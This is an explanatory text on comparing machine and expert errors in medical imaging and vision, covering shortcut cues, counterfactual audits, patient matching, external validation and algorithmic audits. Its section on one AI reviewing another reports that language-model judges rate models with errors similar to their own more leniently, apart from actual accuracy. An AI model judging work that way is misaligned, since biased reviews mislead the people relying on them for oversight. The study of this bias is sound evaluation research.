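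The algorithm and the radiologists differed more in their errors than in their scores. The algorithm made 29 errors, including six that none of the five radiologists made. A majority of the radiologists were wrong on 23 hands, and the algorithm was also wrong on 11 of those, compared with about three expected by chance. Kappa between the algorithm and the radiologists' majority is therefore about 0.35.

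Whether 0.35 is low depends on how much the radiologists' errors overlap with each other's. With only two possible answers, two readers agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement figures that Hendrix and colleagues published can be converted into error consistency. Error consistency between the algorithm and each radiologist ranges from 0.20 to 0.37 and averages 0.29. Between pairs of radiologists, it ranges from 0.09 to 0.43 and averages 0.25. By this measure, the algorithm's errors overlapped with the radiologists' errors, on average, at least as much as the radiologists' errors overlapped with each other's.

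The algorithm made six errors that the radiologists did not. Three were missed fractures, two of which were visible to a human eye despite their blurred edges. The other three were false alarms, which the researchers attributed to the outlines of neighbouring bones crossing the scaphoid and to the scar of an old, healed break. The radiologists' 12 errors were of a different kind. Nine were false alarms, mostly on worn or slightly deformed bones, and three were missed displaced fractures with no clear fracture line.

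A reviewer who checked only the scans that radiologists find hard could easily miss the two evident fractures. A radiologist who read every scan would probably catch them, since all five did. It's hard to say whether six such errors is a lot without knowing how many errors each radiologist made that neither the algorithm nor the other four made.

If someone could always tell whether to believe the algorithm or the radiologists' majority, only the 11 shared errors would remain. But when the radiologists reread the cases four months later with the algorithm's output, none had a significantly higher AUC, and one radiologist's AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.81. Three raised fewer false alarms. The output had a clearer effect on agreement than on accuracy, with agreement rising in five of the ten pairs of radiologists.

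### Removing information from mammograms

Error overlap can show that two strategies differ, but not how. To find out, a reviewer can remove one kind of information from the cases. If a reader's answers stay the same, the reader didn't need it. If they get worse, either the reader was using it or the altered cases look unusual enough to cause mistakes themselves.

Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, compared how radiologists and neural networks read mammograms. They blurred the images, which removes fine detail and leaves broad patterns of light and dark, at nine levels ranging from no blur to the removal of detail on a scale of about 4 mm on the breast. Ten radiologists each read the same 720 exams and said whether each breast had a malignant lesion. They saw each exam only once, at a random level of blur,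 because someone who had already seen the sharp version might remember it. Five neural networks read every exam at every level.

Each radiologist had therefore seen only about a ninth of the possible combinations. To fill in the rest, the researchers fitted a statistical model in which the chance that a reader calls a breast malignant depends on the sum of four numbers, which represent the type of lesion, the particular breast, the reader's own tendency to call things malignant, and the effect of that level of blur on that type of lesion. The last number isolates the effect of blurring from the other three. The researchers used the model to measure how well each group separated malignant breasts from the others. They compared each group only with its own performance on sharp images, because people and networks can't take the test under identical conditions.

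Makino and his co-authors analysed microcalcifications and soft-tissue lesions separately. Microcalcifications are tiny calcium deposits that show up as white specks, and radiologists often have to zoom in to see them. Soft-tissue lesions, such as masses, are larger and more diffuse. Blurring made both the radiologists and the networks worse at detecting microcalcifications, so the test couldn't show whether they used different cues. With soft-tissue lesions, the radiologists did about as well as before but the networks got worse, which means the networks were relying on fine detail that the radiologists didn't need.

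The researchers then trained new networks on blurred images. These separated malignant soft-tissue lesions from other cases about as well as the original networks did on sharp images. The fine detail was therefore unnecessary for soft-tissue lesions, and the original networks had come to depend on it although a more robust cue was available. The result also means that much of the original networks' poor performance on blurred images came from having had no such images in their training. For microcalcifications, training on blurred images helped only slightly, because the blur had removed information that the task needs.

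To find out where the networks were getting this detail, the researchers had seven radiologists mark up to three suspicious regions on each image in 120 of the exams. They then blurred either the marked regions or everything else. For soft-tissue lesions, blurring everything outside the marked regions reduced the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image. Much of the detail the networks used was therefore in places the radiologists had not marked.

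None of this appeared when the researchers pooled the two types of lesion. Radiologists and networks then seemed about equally affected by blur. Suppose, for example, that blurring lowers radiologists' sensitivity by 20 points on microcalcifications and not at all on soft-tissue lesions, and lowers networks' sensitivity by 10 points on each. If the two types are equally common, both groups lose 10 points overall. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a pattern disappears or reverses in pooled data. The reviewer has to know enough medicine to choose the right groups, because the data aren't labeled to show which lesions radiologists diagnose differently.

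Only 62 of the 1,440 breasts were malignant, however, and about 30 of those had soft-tissue lesions. The ten radiologists together made roughly 33 readings of a malignant soft-tissue lesion at each of the nine levels of blur, so a modest effect on them could have gone unnoticed. But the results held for a second network design, and they don't depend on the mildest levels, where radiologists may not even see the blur.

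The researchers also became more cautious between versions. In a preprint with the same title, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) called the networks' soft-tissue cues "spurious" and suggested that the networks were relying on the borders of lesions, which dense breast tissue often hides. In the published paper, they dropped both the word and the suggestion, and concluded only that the networks and radiologists use different features. This conclusion is safer because, although the experiment shows that radiologists can manage without the fine detail, a cue they don't need may still be a real sign of cancer. Finding out takes other tests.

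### Human-like vision and robustness

If non-human strategies were generally fragile, a reviewer could treat a low kappa or an odd result under blurring as a warning in itself. Researchers have tested for this fragility mostly on everyday photographs from ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures in 1,000 categories.

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the parts of a picture that matter to people with those that matter to networks. The human data came from online games in which players revealed the parts they thought would help a partner recognise the object. For each of 84 networks, the researchers calculated which pixels most affected its answer and scored how well these matched the parts that mattered to people, on a scale where 100% is how well people match each other.

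The best match was only 38%. Among networks more accurate than that one, the match worsened as accuracy rose. The most accurate network, at 85.8%, had a match of 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. People mostly chose parts of the object, such as an animal's face, while networks made more use of the surroundings. The trend seems to have continued with vision transformers, a newer type of network. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) reports that larger models, longer training and other standard ways of raising accuracy all made the transformers perceive images less like people do.

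The trade-off may arise because the better networks found valid cues that people don't use, or because they became better at exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet. Fel and colleagues consider the second explanation at least as likely, partly because many of ImageNet's labels are wrong. They also showed that the trade-off is avoidable. When they penalized one vision transformer during training for departing from the human maps, its match with those maps rose from 29% to 73%, and its accuracy rose by about 4%.

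Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, studied how well 491 networks perform on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. They compared the networks' internal representations, the lists of numbers that networks convert pictures into, with over 425,000 human judgments of how similar two pictures are. Among networks with equal accuracy on ImageNet, those whose representations better matched the human judgments did better on sketches, paintings, and photographs that most networks misclassify.

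They also found that the most and the least human-like networks learned new categories from a few examples better than those in between. Their explanation comes from information theory. Imagine a person teaching a network by answering questions such as "is this more like a dog or a cat?" If the two disagree on a share ε of such questions, each answer conveys

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of information. This is 1 bit if they always agree (ε = 0), about 0.53 bits if they disagree 10% of the time, and nothing if they disagree half the time. If they always disagree, it is 1 bit again, because the network can simply reverse every answer. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that resembling people is often enough for a network to learn efficiently and generalise well, but isn't necessary.

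Comparing existing networks can't show whether the resemblance itself helps, since human-like networks may differ from others in many ways. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) instead made several existing networks more human-like and observed the effects. They adjusted a "teacher" network to match 4.7 million choices in which people saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. They then had the teacher label ten million new sets of three pictures and used those labels to retrain the other networks. One network had placed lizards close to plants and fruit with similar colours or textures, but after retraining it placed them closer to other animals.

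The retrained networks were more robust as well as more human-like. With only one labelled example of each category to learn from, their accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also improved when the new pictures came from different subgroups of the same category, a form of distribution shift. On natural photographs chosen because networks tend to get them wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The preprint *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) reports a useful but modest average gain of 2.6 points over six altered versions of ImageNet.

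This is the best evidence that human-like representations make a system more robust. It isn't conclusive, because the retraining also taught the networks how categories relate, and that knowledge might have helped whether or not it came from people. Muttenthaler and colleagues also point out that human judgment has flaws, so a perfect match with it may not be desirable.

The results are much weaker for adversarial attacks, which here are changes to a picture that people can barely see. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) attacked 118 networks and compared how well they resisted with their scores on 106 benchmarks, many of which measure similarity to human or animal vision. Average similarity to recordings from the visual cortex explained at most 13% of the variation in resistance. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7%, and only for the mildest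 attack. Under stronger attacks, networks that scored well on behavioural benchmarks often did worse. Some individual benchmarks predicted resistance well, especially ones about how networks handle shape and texture.

Networks that resist adversarial attacks needn't be human-like either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that 17 of the most resistant networks agreed with people's judgments only 61% to 73% of the time, against a ceiling of 86% to 88% set by people's own consistency. Within this group, the more resistant networks were no closer to people. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compared networks' internal representation of a category with how natural images vary. The match improved with robustness, but was barely better than chance even in the most robust networks.

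An un-human strategy is a modest sign that a system may fail under natural changes, such as a new style of picture, but a poor guide to how it will handle deliberate attacks. It's unclear how far the link with natural changes holds in medicine. People recognise dogs and chairs extremely well in all conditions, which makes them a good model to copy. They are much less reliable at finding cancers or broken wrists, and copying a radiologist's habits might remove a valid cue along with the bad ones. When a reviewer finds that a medical system departs from expert practice, the sensible response is to test it under the changes it is likely to meet, rather than to reject it.

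### One AI reviewing another

Experts are scarce, so companies increasingly use one language model to check another's work. This works best if the two models make different mistakes. Goel and his co-authors found that as language models improve, their mistakes become more alike.

CAPA adapts error consistency to fix two problems. In a multiple-choice test, two models can both be wrong but choose different answers, and error consistency counts that as agreement. It also ignores confidence. A model that gives two options 51% and 49% is almost identical to one that gives them 49% and 51%, but error consistency treats them as choosing opposite answers. CAPA instead uses the chance that two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. It then corrects for accuracy with the same formula as error consistency.

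Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group that came from different developers. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups, even after the correction for accuracy. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models that had extra training to follow instructions. This suggests that similar training methods may be part of the cause.

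The researchers also tested how this similarity affects reviews. Nine models judged whether other models' written answers were right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, and this held after the researchers controlled for the models' actual accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, although the smaller Qwen scored 41% and Llama 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

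These results come from multiple-choice questions and from models that are now almost two years old or older, so the trend may be weaker or stronger in long written work and in today's models. The results also show only a correlation. To prove that similarity causes the lenient marking, researchers would have to make a model less similar without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do that. Similarity should matter less where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, and hardly at all where a proof checker such as Lean does the checking.

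The error table for the two radiologists also applies to two models that answer yes or no on other tasks. The more errors the models share, the more often they agree, and the weaker their agreement is as evidence that they are right.

A weaker reviewer can catch more of a model's errors than a stronger one if it shares fewer of them. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. A reviewer with 80% accuracy and independent errors would get 80 of the 100 missed cases right, while a reviewer with 90% accuracy that shares 60 of the model's errors would get only 40 right. But the weaker reviewer would also wrongly dispute 180 of the 900 correct answers, compared with 40 for the stronger one. Someone choosing an AI reviewer should measure both the errors it catches and the correct answers it disputes, using cases with known answers, and decide how many false alarms the people who settle the disputes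 can handle.

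## Telling a real signal from an artefact

Blurring mammograms couldn't show whether the fine detail the networks relied on was a sign of cancer. An unfamiliar cue is a real signal if it comes from the disease or the patient's body, and an artefact if it comes from how people took, selected or labelled the images.

A reviewer can run four tests on such a cue. Each checks something different, and none is conclusive alone. The second involves confounders, which are variables, such as the choice of scanner, that are correlated with both the disease and the image's appearance.

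| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or alter the cue | Whether the system uses it | Whether the cue is valid |
| Compare patients matched on suspected confounders | How much accuracy depends on those variables | Whether other variables matter |
| Move to a site where the cue should break | Whether accuracy survives there | Whether both sites share an artefact |
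| Look for a biological or causal route | When the cue should work and when it should fail | Whether the system uses that route |

### Changing one thing in the image

Surgeons often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it, so ink and cancer tend to appear together in photographs. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes a test in which researchers compared a skin-cancer program's output before and after they marked the patient's skin. Because the mole stayed the same, the test is convincing evidence that the program, which already had European approval, relied partly on the ink.

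Ink is an easy case because people can see where it is. Covering part of an image works less well when the cue and the disease are in the same place. *Mask of Truth* (2025) reports that covering parts of chest X-rays gave strong evidence of shortcuts, but the same test found no sign of them in networks that detect glaucoma from photographs of the retina. The glaucoma networks may still rely on shortcuts, since a network can use the right part of the eye but the wrong feature within it.

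An unchanged score is also ambiguous if two cues carry the same information. Suppose a scanner leaves both a printed tag and a faint grey tint on its images. If a reviewer removes the tag, the network may do just as well using the tint, and the reviewer would wrongly conclude that the scanner doesn't matter.

### An audit of five skin-cancer classifiers

Nobody can cover up redness, hair or skin texture one at a time in a photograph. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues instead trained generative models, which produce images, to alter a photograph until a classifier's output changed. Researchers call the altered pictures counterfactual images because they show how the photograph would have had to differ for the classifier to give a different output.

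The audit covered five classifiers that can separate melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless growths that resemble it. DeepDerm is a copy of a well-known academic system whose developers had reported dermatologist-level accuracy. ModelDerm 2018 is an early version of a system that later received approval in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are smartphone apps, and SIIM-ISIC is a smaller copy of a competition winner. The researchers used ordinary photographs and dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a device that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers.

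They trained ten generative models, one for each classifier and type of image. Training reduced a total penalty with three parts:

penalty = (looks unreal) + (misses the requested score) + 3 × (strays from the original)

The first part grows when a second network can tell the altered picture from a real one. The second grows when the classifier's score for the picture is far from the score the researchers asked for. The third grows when the model can't reconstruct the original from the altered picture. An earlier version of the method gave the third part a weight of 100, but the researchers lowered it to 3 because people had to be able to see the changes.

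DeGrave and his co-authors also fixed a flaw in the earlier method, which had compared altered pictures with real ones that had the requested score. If most high-scoring photographs happened to contain a ruler, the model could learn to add rulers even if they had no effect on the classifier. DeGrave's team instead compared the altered pictures with real photographs of every score, so the model gained little by adding anything that didn't affect the classifier.

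For each image, the generative model made one version that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. The researchers kept an image only if this worked for all five classifiers and dermatologists saw no obvious glitches in the results. They used 92 ordinary photographs and 100 dermoscopic images, which gave 960 pairs across the five classifiers.

Two dermatologists then examined the pairs without knowing which classifier was involved or which version it had called malignant. For each pair, they chose the picture that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. After each dermatologist had done 100 pairs, the researchers grouped the descriptions into a standard list, which the dermatologists could still add to. The researchers counted a feature as pointing towards cancer if the malignant version showed more of it at least twice as often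 as the benign version did.

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards malignant | Yes |
| Irregular pigment network | Towards malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | Yes |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Towards malignant, mainly for SIIM-ISIC | Yes |
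| Pinker surrounding skin | Direction depends on the classifier | No |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Direction depends on the classifier | Not in diagnostic guidelines |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic images | No |
| More visible skin grooves | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | No |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards malignant in ordinary photographs | No |

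Darker lesions were the most common difference for every classifier and appeared in most of the pairs. All five classifiers therefore used at least some of the features doctors use. ModelDerm behaved oddly on dermoscopic images because it had never trained on any.

To check a result without relying on the generative models, the researchers shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images in their collection. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's average score by up to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised Scanoma's. A clinic's lighting or camera settings could therefore change a classification. Pinkness is the clearest artefact in the table, because it often spread evenly across the picture, as a camera's colour balance would. It also moved the two classifiers' scores in opposite directions, which a real sign of melanoma shouldn't do.

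Other features in the bottom half of the table may carry real information. Brown spots can reflect years of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, and hair and grooves help show where on the body a mole is. But the link between hair and melanoma could also be an accident of the training data. Roxana Daneshjou, a Stanford dermatologist who helped lead the study, suggested in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a training set might happen to contain many melanomas on hairy skin. The audit can't show which explanation is correct.

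Darker surrounding skin is more worrying, because it might mean more false alarms for people with dark skin. It was the second most common difference in ordinary photographs, and it was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, which had trained only on light skin. The dermatologists could not tell whether the generative model was changing skin tone or merely dimming the photograph.

Scanoma agreed most with the dermatologists about which picture looked more like melanoma, but other classifiers were more accurate, so agreement with experts was a poor guide to accuracy here. None of the five classifiers did well on 282 images from outside their training data, which makes the audit weak evidence about systems that outperform doctors. The method also depends on people noticing and naming the changes. It is good at finding visible cues that a classifier uses badly, but it would miss a texture that no dermatologist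 can see.

### Matching patients

Counterfactual images can show that a classifier uses a cue, but not how much of the classifier's accuracy depends on that cue. Matching can measure this. At the imaginary hospital A, where the scanner tag matched the disease 90% of the time, one scanner was used for 90 ill patients and 10 healthy ones, and the other for 10 ill and 90 healthy. A reviewer can keep ten ill and ten healthy patients from each scanner. The tag now gives no information about the disease, so the tag classifier gets 20 of these 40 patients right. The shape classifier should still get about 36 right. The drawback is that the reviewer can't use the other 160 patients.

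*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to a network that looked for hip fractures. The dataset had 23,602 X-rays from 9,024 patients, and 3% of the images showed a fracture. The network's AUC was 0.78. Other networks could tell from the X-ray alone the scanner model (AUC 1.00) and whether the order was marked as a priority (AUC 0.79). Priority orders presumably reflect a doctor's suspicion of a fracture, so a network that recognised these orders would partly be repeating the doctor's opinion.

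A model given only hospital variables, such as the scanner and the order's priority, and no image predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89. Adding the image didn't improve its predictions. The researchers then tested the image network on increasingly well-matched patients.

| Test patients | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls as well | 0.67 |
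| Matched on hospital variables as well | 0.52 |

The last score is no better than guessing. However, matching had reduced the test set from 5,970 images to 411, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.46 to 0.58, and the network may have learned a little about fractures themselves. Most of its apparent skill still came from the patients' circumstances and the hospital's routines.

The drop from 0.76 to 0.67 counts less against the network than the drop to 0.52, because a recent fall is a good reason to suspect a broken hip. But the doctor already knows about the fall and may count it twice. Suppose the odds of a fracture are 1 to 32 and a fall multiplies them by four, giving odds of 1 to 8, or a probability of 11%. If the network's high score only reflects the fall, it adds no information. A doctor who treats it as separate evidence of the same strength will multiply by four again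 and get odds of 1 to 2, or 33%.

Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who makes this mistake by combining the network's score with the patient's details as if they were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, while a model that learned how the two overlap reached 0.86. The difference is small, but AUC depends only on how patients are ranked, so it might not reveal that a doctor overestimates everyone's risk.

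Another team's hip-fracture network passed the test. Its AUC stayed at 0.99 when the same researchers matched patients, which is good evidence that it was detecting fractures. However, the matching was less thorough because the other team had recorded fewer variables, and matching can't rule out confounders that nobody recorded.

### Hospitals where the cue should break

A reviewer who doesn't know which variables to match on can test the system at a hospital with different equipment and routines. Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed that many of these teams had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. Any difference between the sources would then predict the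 disease.

The researchers built two datasets to test this. The first copied the earlier teams' approach and combined 408 X-rays, collected from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 from one American hospital. The second used only images from the Valencia region of Spain, which should have made the two groups more alike. But the positive images still came from several hospitals, and the negative ones came from one hospital at a different time.

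The networks had an AUC of about 0.99 on new images from the dataset they had trained on. On the other dataset, the AUC fell to 0.76 or 0.70, depending on which dataset they had trained on, according to DeGrave's thesis. Nine other network designs showed the same pattern, so the problem wasn't specific to one design.

A drop in performance at a new hospital can have other causes. X-rays in scientific papers probably show unusually obvious disease. The Spanish hospitals, however, had identified patients by laboratory tests, so some patients may have had normal-looking lungs. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained.

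They then looked for the cues responsible. Heat maps often highlighted the edges of the image, the shoulders, and the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left and right. These letters differed in style between the sources. The researchers swapped the letters between one COVID-negative and one COVID-positive X-ray and changed nothing else. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had a bigger effect on the negative image, and none did on the positive one.

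Good performance at a new hospital can mislead too, because a shortcut may also work there. In the Spanish data, 58% of the positive images but only 5% of the negative ones used a front-to-back view, which hospitals tend to choose for sicker patients. A rule based only on the view would have an AUC of 0.77 on those images. At another hospital that chose views the same way, the rule would pass an external test without detecting any disease.

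DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, but their evidence is incomplete. They measured directly that about half of the performance above guessing disappeared at the new hospitals. For the remaining performance, they showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray view at new hospitals, but they did not show how much the COVID-19 networks relied on either. A separate experiment showed that the differences a network could learn included real changes in the lungs.

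Careful data collection can prevent some of these problems. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each test for one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can separate patients with COVID-19 from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. Both shortcuts appeared in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists assembled, but neither appeared in three collections that medical professionals curated.

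### Knees, retinas and causal routes

Knowing how a cue arises helps a reviewer predict when it will fail. For example, DeGrave describes networks that recognised a collapsed lung partly by the chest drain. The link is real, because doctors insert drains to treat collapsed lungs. But the cue is missing in untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

Sometimes a model can predict a trait from an image even though there is no believable way for the trait to affect the image. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* describes how researchers at Dartmouth Health trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether people drank beer or ate refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

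A more likely explanation is that the network recognised the clinic. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, found that a network could identify the clinical centre from a knee X-ray with over 95% accuracy, and that patients differed between centres. If people near one centre eat more beans, recognising the centre is enough to predict bean-eating better than chance. Sex and body size may also play a part, since both affect the knee and are associated with drinking habits. According to Healthcare in Europe, removing the known confounders helped only slightly because the networks found other hidden patterns. One could even learn the year the X-ray was taken.

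The results for retinal photographs look just as strange at first, because eye doctors can't normally tell a man's retina from a woman's. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), researchers trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999 people. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 and age to within 3.26 years on average. The AUC was 0.71 for smoking and 0.70 for heart attacks and similar events.

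The retinal result for smoking is more believable than the beer result, despite its slightly lower AUC, because smoking could plausibly affect the retina. It damages blood vessels, and the retina is full of them. The networks also used different parts of the eye for different predictions, such as the vessels or the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But smokers differ from other people in age and sex, which the networks could detect, so some of the 0.71 AUC may come from those differences.

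The evidence for a real signal is stronger for sex. To produce an AUC of 0.97, a confounder would have to match sex almost perfectly, which is hard to imagine for a camera setting or a clinic. DeGrave describes a follow-up study that measured features of the retina by more traditional means. It found a few that differ between the sexes, but they explained only part of the networks' performance. It's unclear whether the remaining cues are too subtle for people to learn to see.

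A cue can therefore be real before anyone can explain it. Predicting sex doesn't help a doctor, who already knows it, but the ECG program in the EAGLE trial used a similarly invisible signal to find weak hearts. The lack of a known route is a reason to test at more sites and keep checking, but not to reject a system that does well on the other tests. Accepting an artefact because someone can explain it is an easier mistake to make, since a clever person can invent a route for almost anything. If the knee networks had predicted coffee drinking, someone would probably have proposed that caffeine affects bone.

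### Race in X-rays

Networks that recognise race from medical images are a harder case. Gichoya and colleagues studied them in work that first appeared as a preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021). DeGrave notes that doctors are not known to be able to recognise race from such images, and that a search for confounders found no clear basis for the networks' success. The signal seems to be real by the four tests. A diagnostic system that uses it may still harm patients, and the tests won't necessarily reveal the harm.

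Suppose 200 people in each of two racial groups have a disease. Doctors have recorded all 200 cases in the first group but only the 100 most obvious ones in the second. A network that couldn't recognise race would have to apply one standard to everyone, but one that can may learn to reproduce this pattern and require more obvious signs in the second group. Say it finds 180 cases in the first group and 90 in the second, all of them recorded.

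| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 200 |
| Cases in the records | 200 | 100 |
| Cases the network finds | 180 | 90 |
| Sensitivity against the records | 90% | 90% |
| True sensitivity | 90% | 45% |

The network looks perfectly fair when judged by the records. Testing it at another hospital won't help if the doctors there have the same habits. Deleting race from the patient's file won't help either, because the network can infer race from the image. A reviewer can't cover up the features that carry this information, because nobody knows which ones they are.

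The reviewer can find a better answer key, such as results from a more thorough test, like a CT scan, for every patient in a sample. These results will reveal the missing cases in the second group. The reviewer can also compare the network's scores for patients from different groups whose disease is equally severe on that test. A consistent difference would suggest that the network is using race, or something correlated with it, and not merely able to recognise it.

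Using such a signal isn't always harmful. Some diseases are more common in some groups, and doctors routinely consider age and sex. But race is a social category that people record, and its link with a disease often depends on income, housing or access to care, which vary by place and can change. Whether a more accurate system may treat patients differently by race is also partly an ethical question, which accuracy tests can't answer.

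### Audits of newer foundation models

Most of the systems in these audits are small networks from before 2021. Developers now often start from a foundation model, and *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) points out that a single shortcut in such a model can spread to everything built on it.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models for chest X-rays, ElixrB and Ark+, along with some older networks. It added one chosen disease to an X-ray and checked which answers changed, whereas the dermatology audit altered an image until the model changed its answer and then asked doctors what was different. The image editor in *RoentMod* follows a written instruction, such as to add fluid around the lungs, and leaves the rest of the patient's anatomy largely unchanged.

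The researchers added signs of one disease to X-rays that had shown none. A model that recognises each disease by its own signs should raise its score for the added disease and not change its scores for unrelated diseases. But every existing model they tested also changed its scores for other diseases. In ElixrB, adding one disease could move an image up by 58 to 75 percentile points in the model's ranking for pneumonia or for fluid in the lungs. Ark+ relied least on such shortcuts, but adding a lung mass still moved images up by 20 to 58 percentile points in its rankings for the other diseases.

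The models seem to have learned partly to recognise a sick patient, rather than each disease separately. Ordinary accuracy figures can hide this, because sick patients often do have several diseases at once. Of the five models compared, Ark+ had the highest AUC for five of the six diseases on a Spanish collection of X-rays. The shortcut would do most harm to a patient with one conspicuous problem, because the model might report others that aren't there.

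The size of the effect is uncertain because the editor sometimes added more than the researchers had asked for. Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. But when instructed to add some other disease, the editor also added an enlarged heart in at least 35% of images, and in 92% when instructed to add fluid in the lungs. A model that reported an enlarged heart in those images was correct. These additions can't explain the whole effect, since adding fluid in the lungs also changed the scores for hernia.

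Cooke and colleagues also trained a new network on a mixture of real and edited X-rays. On the Spanish images, which came from outside its training data, its AUC for hernia was 0.90, compared with 0.78 for a similar network trained only on real images. For lung masses, the AUCs were 0.83 and 0.84 respectively. The overall improvement suggests that the shortcuts had been causing errors, although some of it may come from having more training images. The edited images also introduced a new fault. Each had only one added disease, so the network tended to underestimate a second disease when it had found a first. A model repaired in this way therefore needs to be tested again, especially on patients with several diseases.

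## Auditing a medical system that outperforms specialists

Reviewers can test whether a cue is real only if they know which cue to test. If they don't, they can start from the system's errors. The best worked example is a network that finds hip fractures on X-rays. It outscored every radiologist in its test, and its developers then looked for cases it would get badly wrong.

### The steps of an audit

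*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that a hospital or developer can follow. The auditors first write down what the system is for and what it should improve for patients. The hip-fracture network, for example, was meant to read X-rays in emergency departments so that patients with a fracture would reach a surgical team sooner.

Next, the auditors list what could go wrong in the software and in the clinic using it, and rank each failure by its likely severity and frequency. The hip-fracture audit scored both from 1 to 4. The top severity score meant possible injury or death, and the top frequency score meant several times a day. Auditors use the ranking only to decide what to test first, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating any particular score as safe.

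The auditors then measure accuracy in subgroups they chose in advance, such as patients over 80 or fractures in a particular part of the bone. A clinician also reads every error and looks for anything they have in common. If the auditors can run the system themselves, they may alter its inputs, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the letters on COVID-19 X-rays. Afterwards the auditors decide whether to retrain the system, change its operating point, exclude certain patients from its use, or withdraw it.

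A system's errors need this attention because they may not resemble a doctor's, as with the scaphoid fractures. According to Liu and colleagues, about 60% to 70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, such as not searching the whole image or stopping after finding one abnormality. A network always processes the whole image, so its errors probably have other causes.

### A better score and a worse operating point

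Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues carried out the hip-fracture audit in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022). Their network had learned from 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. They tested it on 400 new X-rays from the same hospital, half of them with a fracture. Five radiologists, including three specialists in bones and joints, read the same X-rays.

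The network's AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for the radiologists. At its operating point of 0.62, the network had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%, and no doctor in the study beat it on either. But the comparison somewhat favours the network, because the radiologists knew nothing about the patients' histories and the main analysis counted only "definitely fracture" as a positive answer. When the researchers also counted less certain answers that leaned towards a fracture, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985.

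The researchers then tried the network on 81 X-rays from Stanford University Medical Center in California, 40 of which showed a fracture. The AUC stayed high, at 0.980, but at the same operating point sensitivity fell to 75.0%, so the network missed ten of the 40 fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues judged that this would make it unusable at Stanford.

AUC can stay high while sensitivity falls because it depends only on how the cases rank. Suppose two fractures score 0.90 and 0.30, and two healthy hips score 0.05 and 0.01. Both fractures outrank both healthy hips, so the AUC is 1, but an operating point of 0.62 misses one of the fractures. Similarly, many fractures at Stanford scored lower than they would have in Adelaide but still higher than most healthy hips. When the researchers lowered the operating point to 0.0001, sensitivity rose to 97.4% and specificity fell from 100% to 87.8%.

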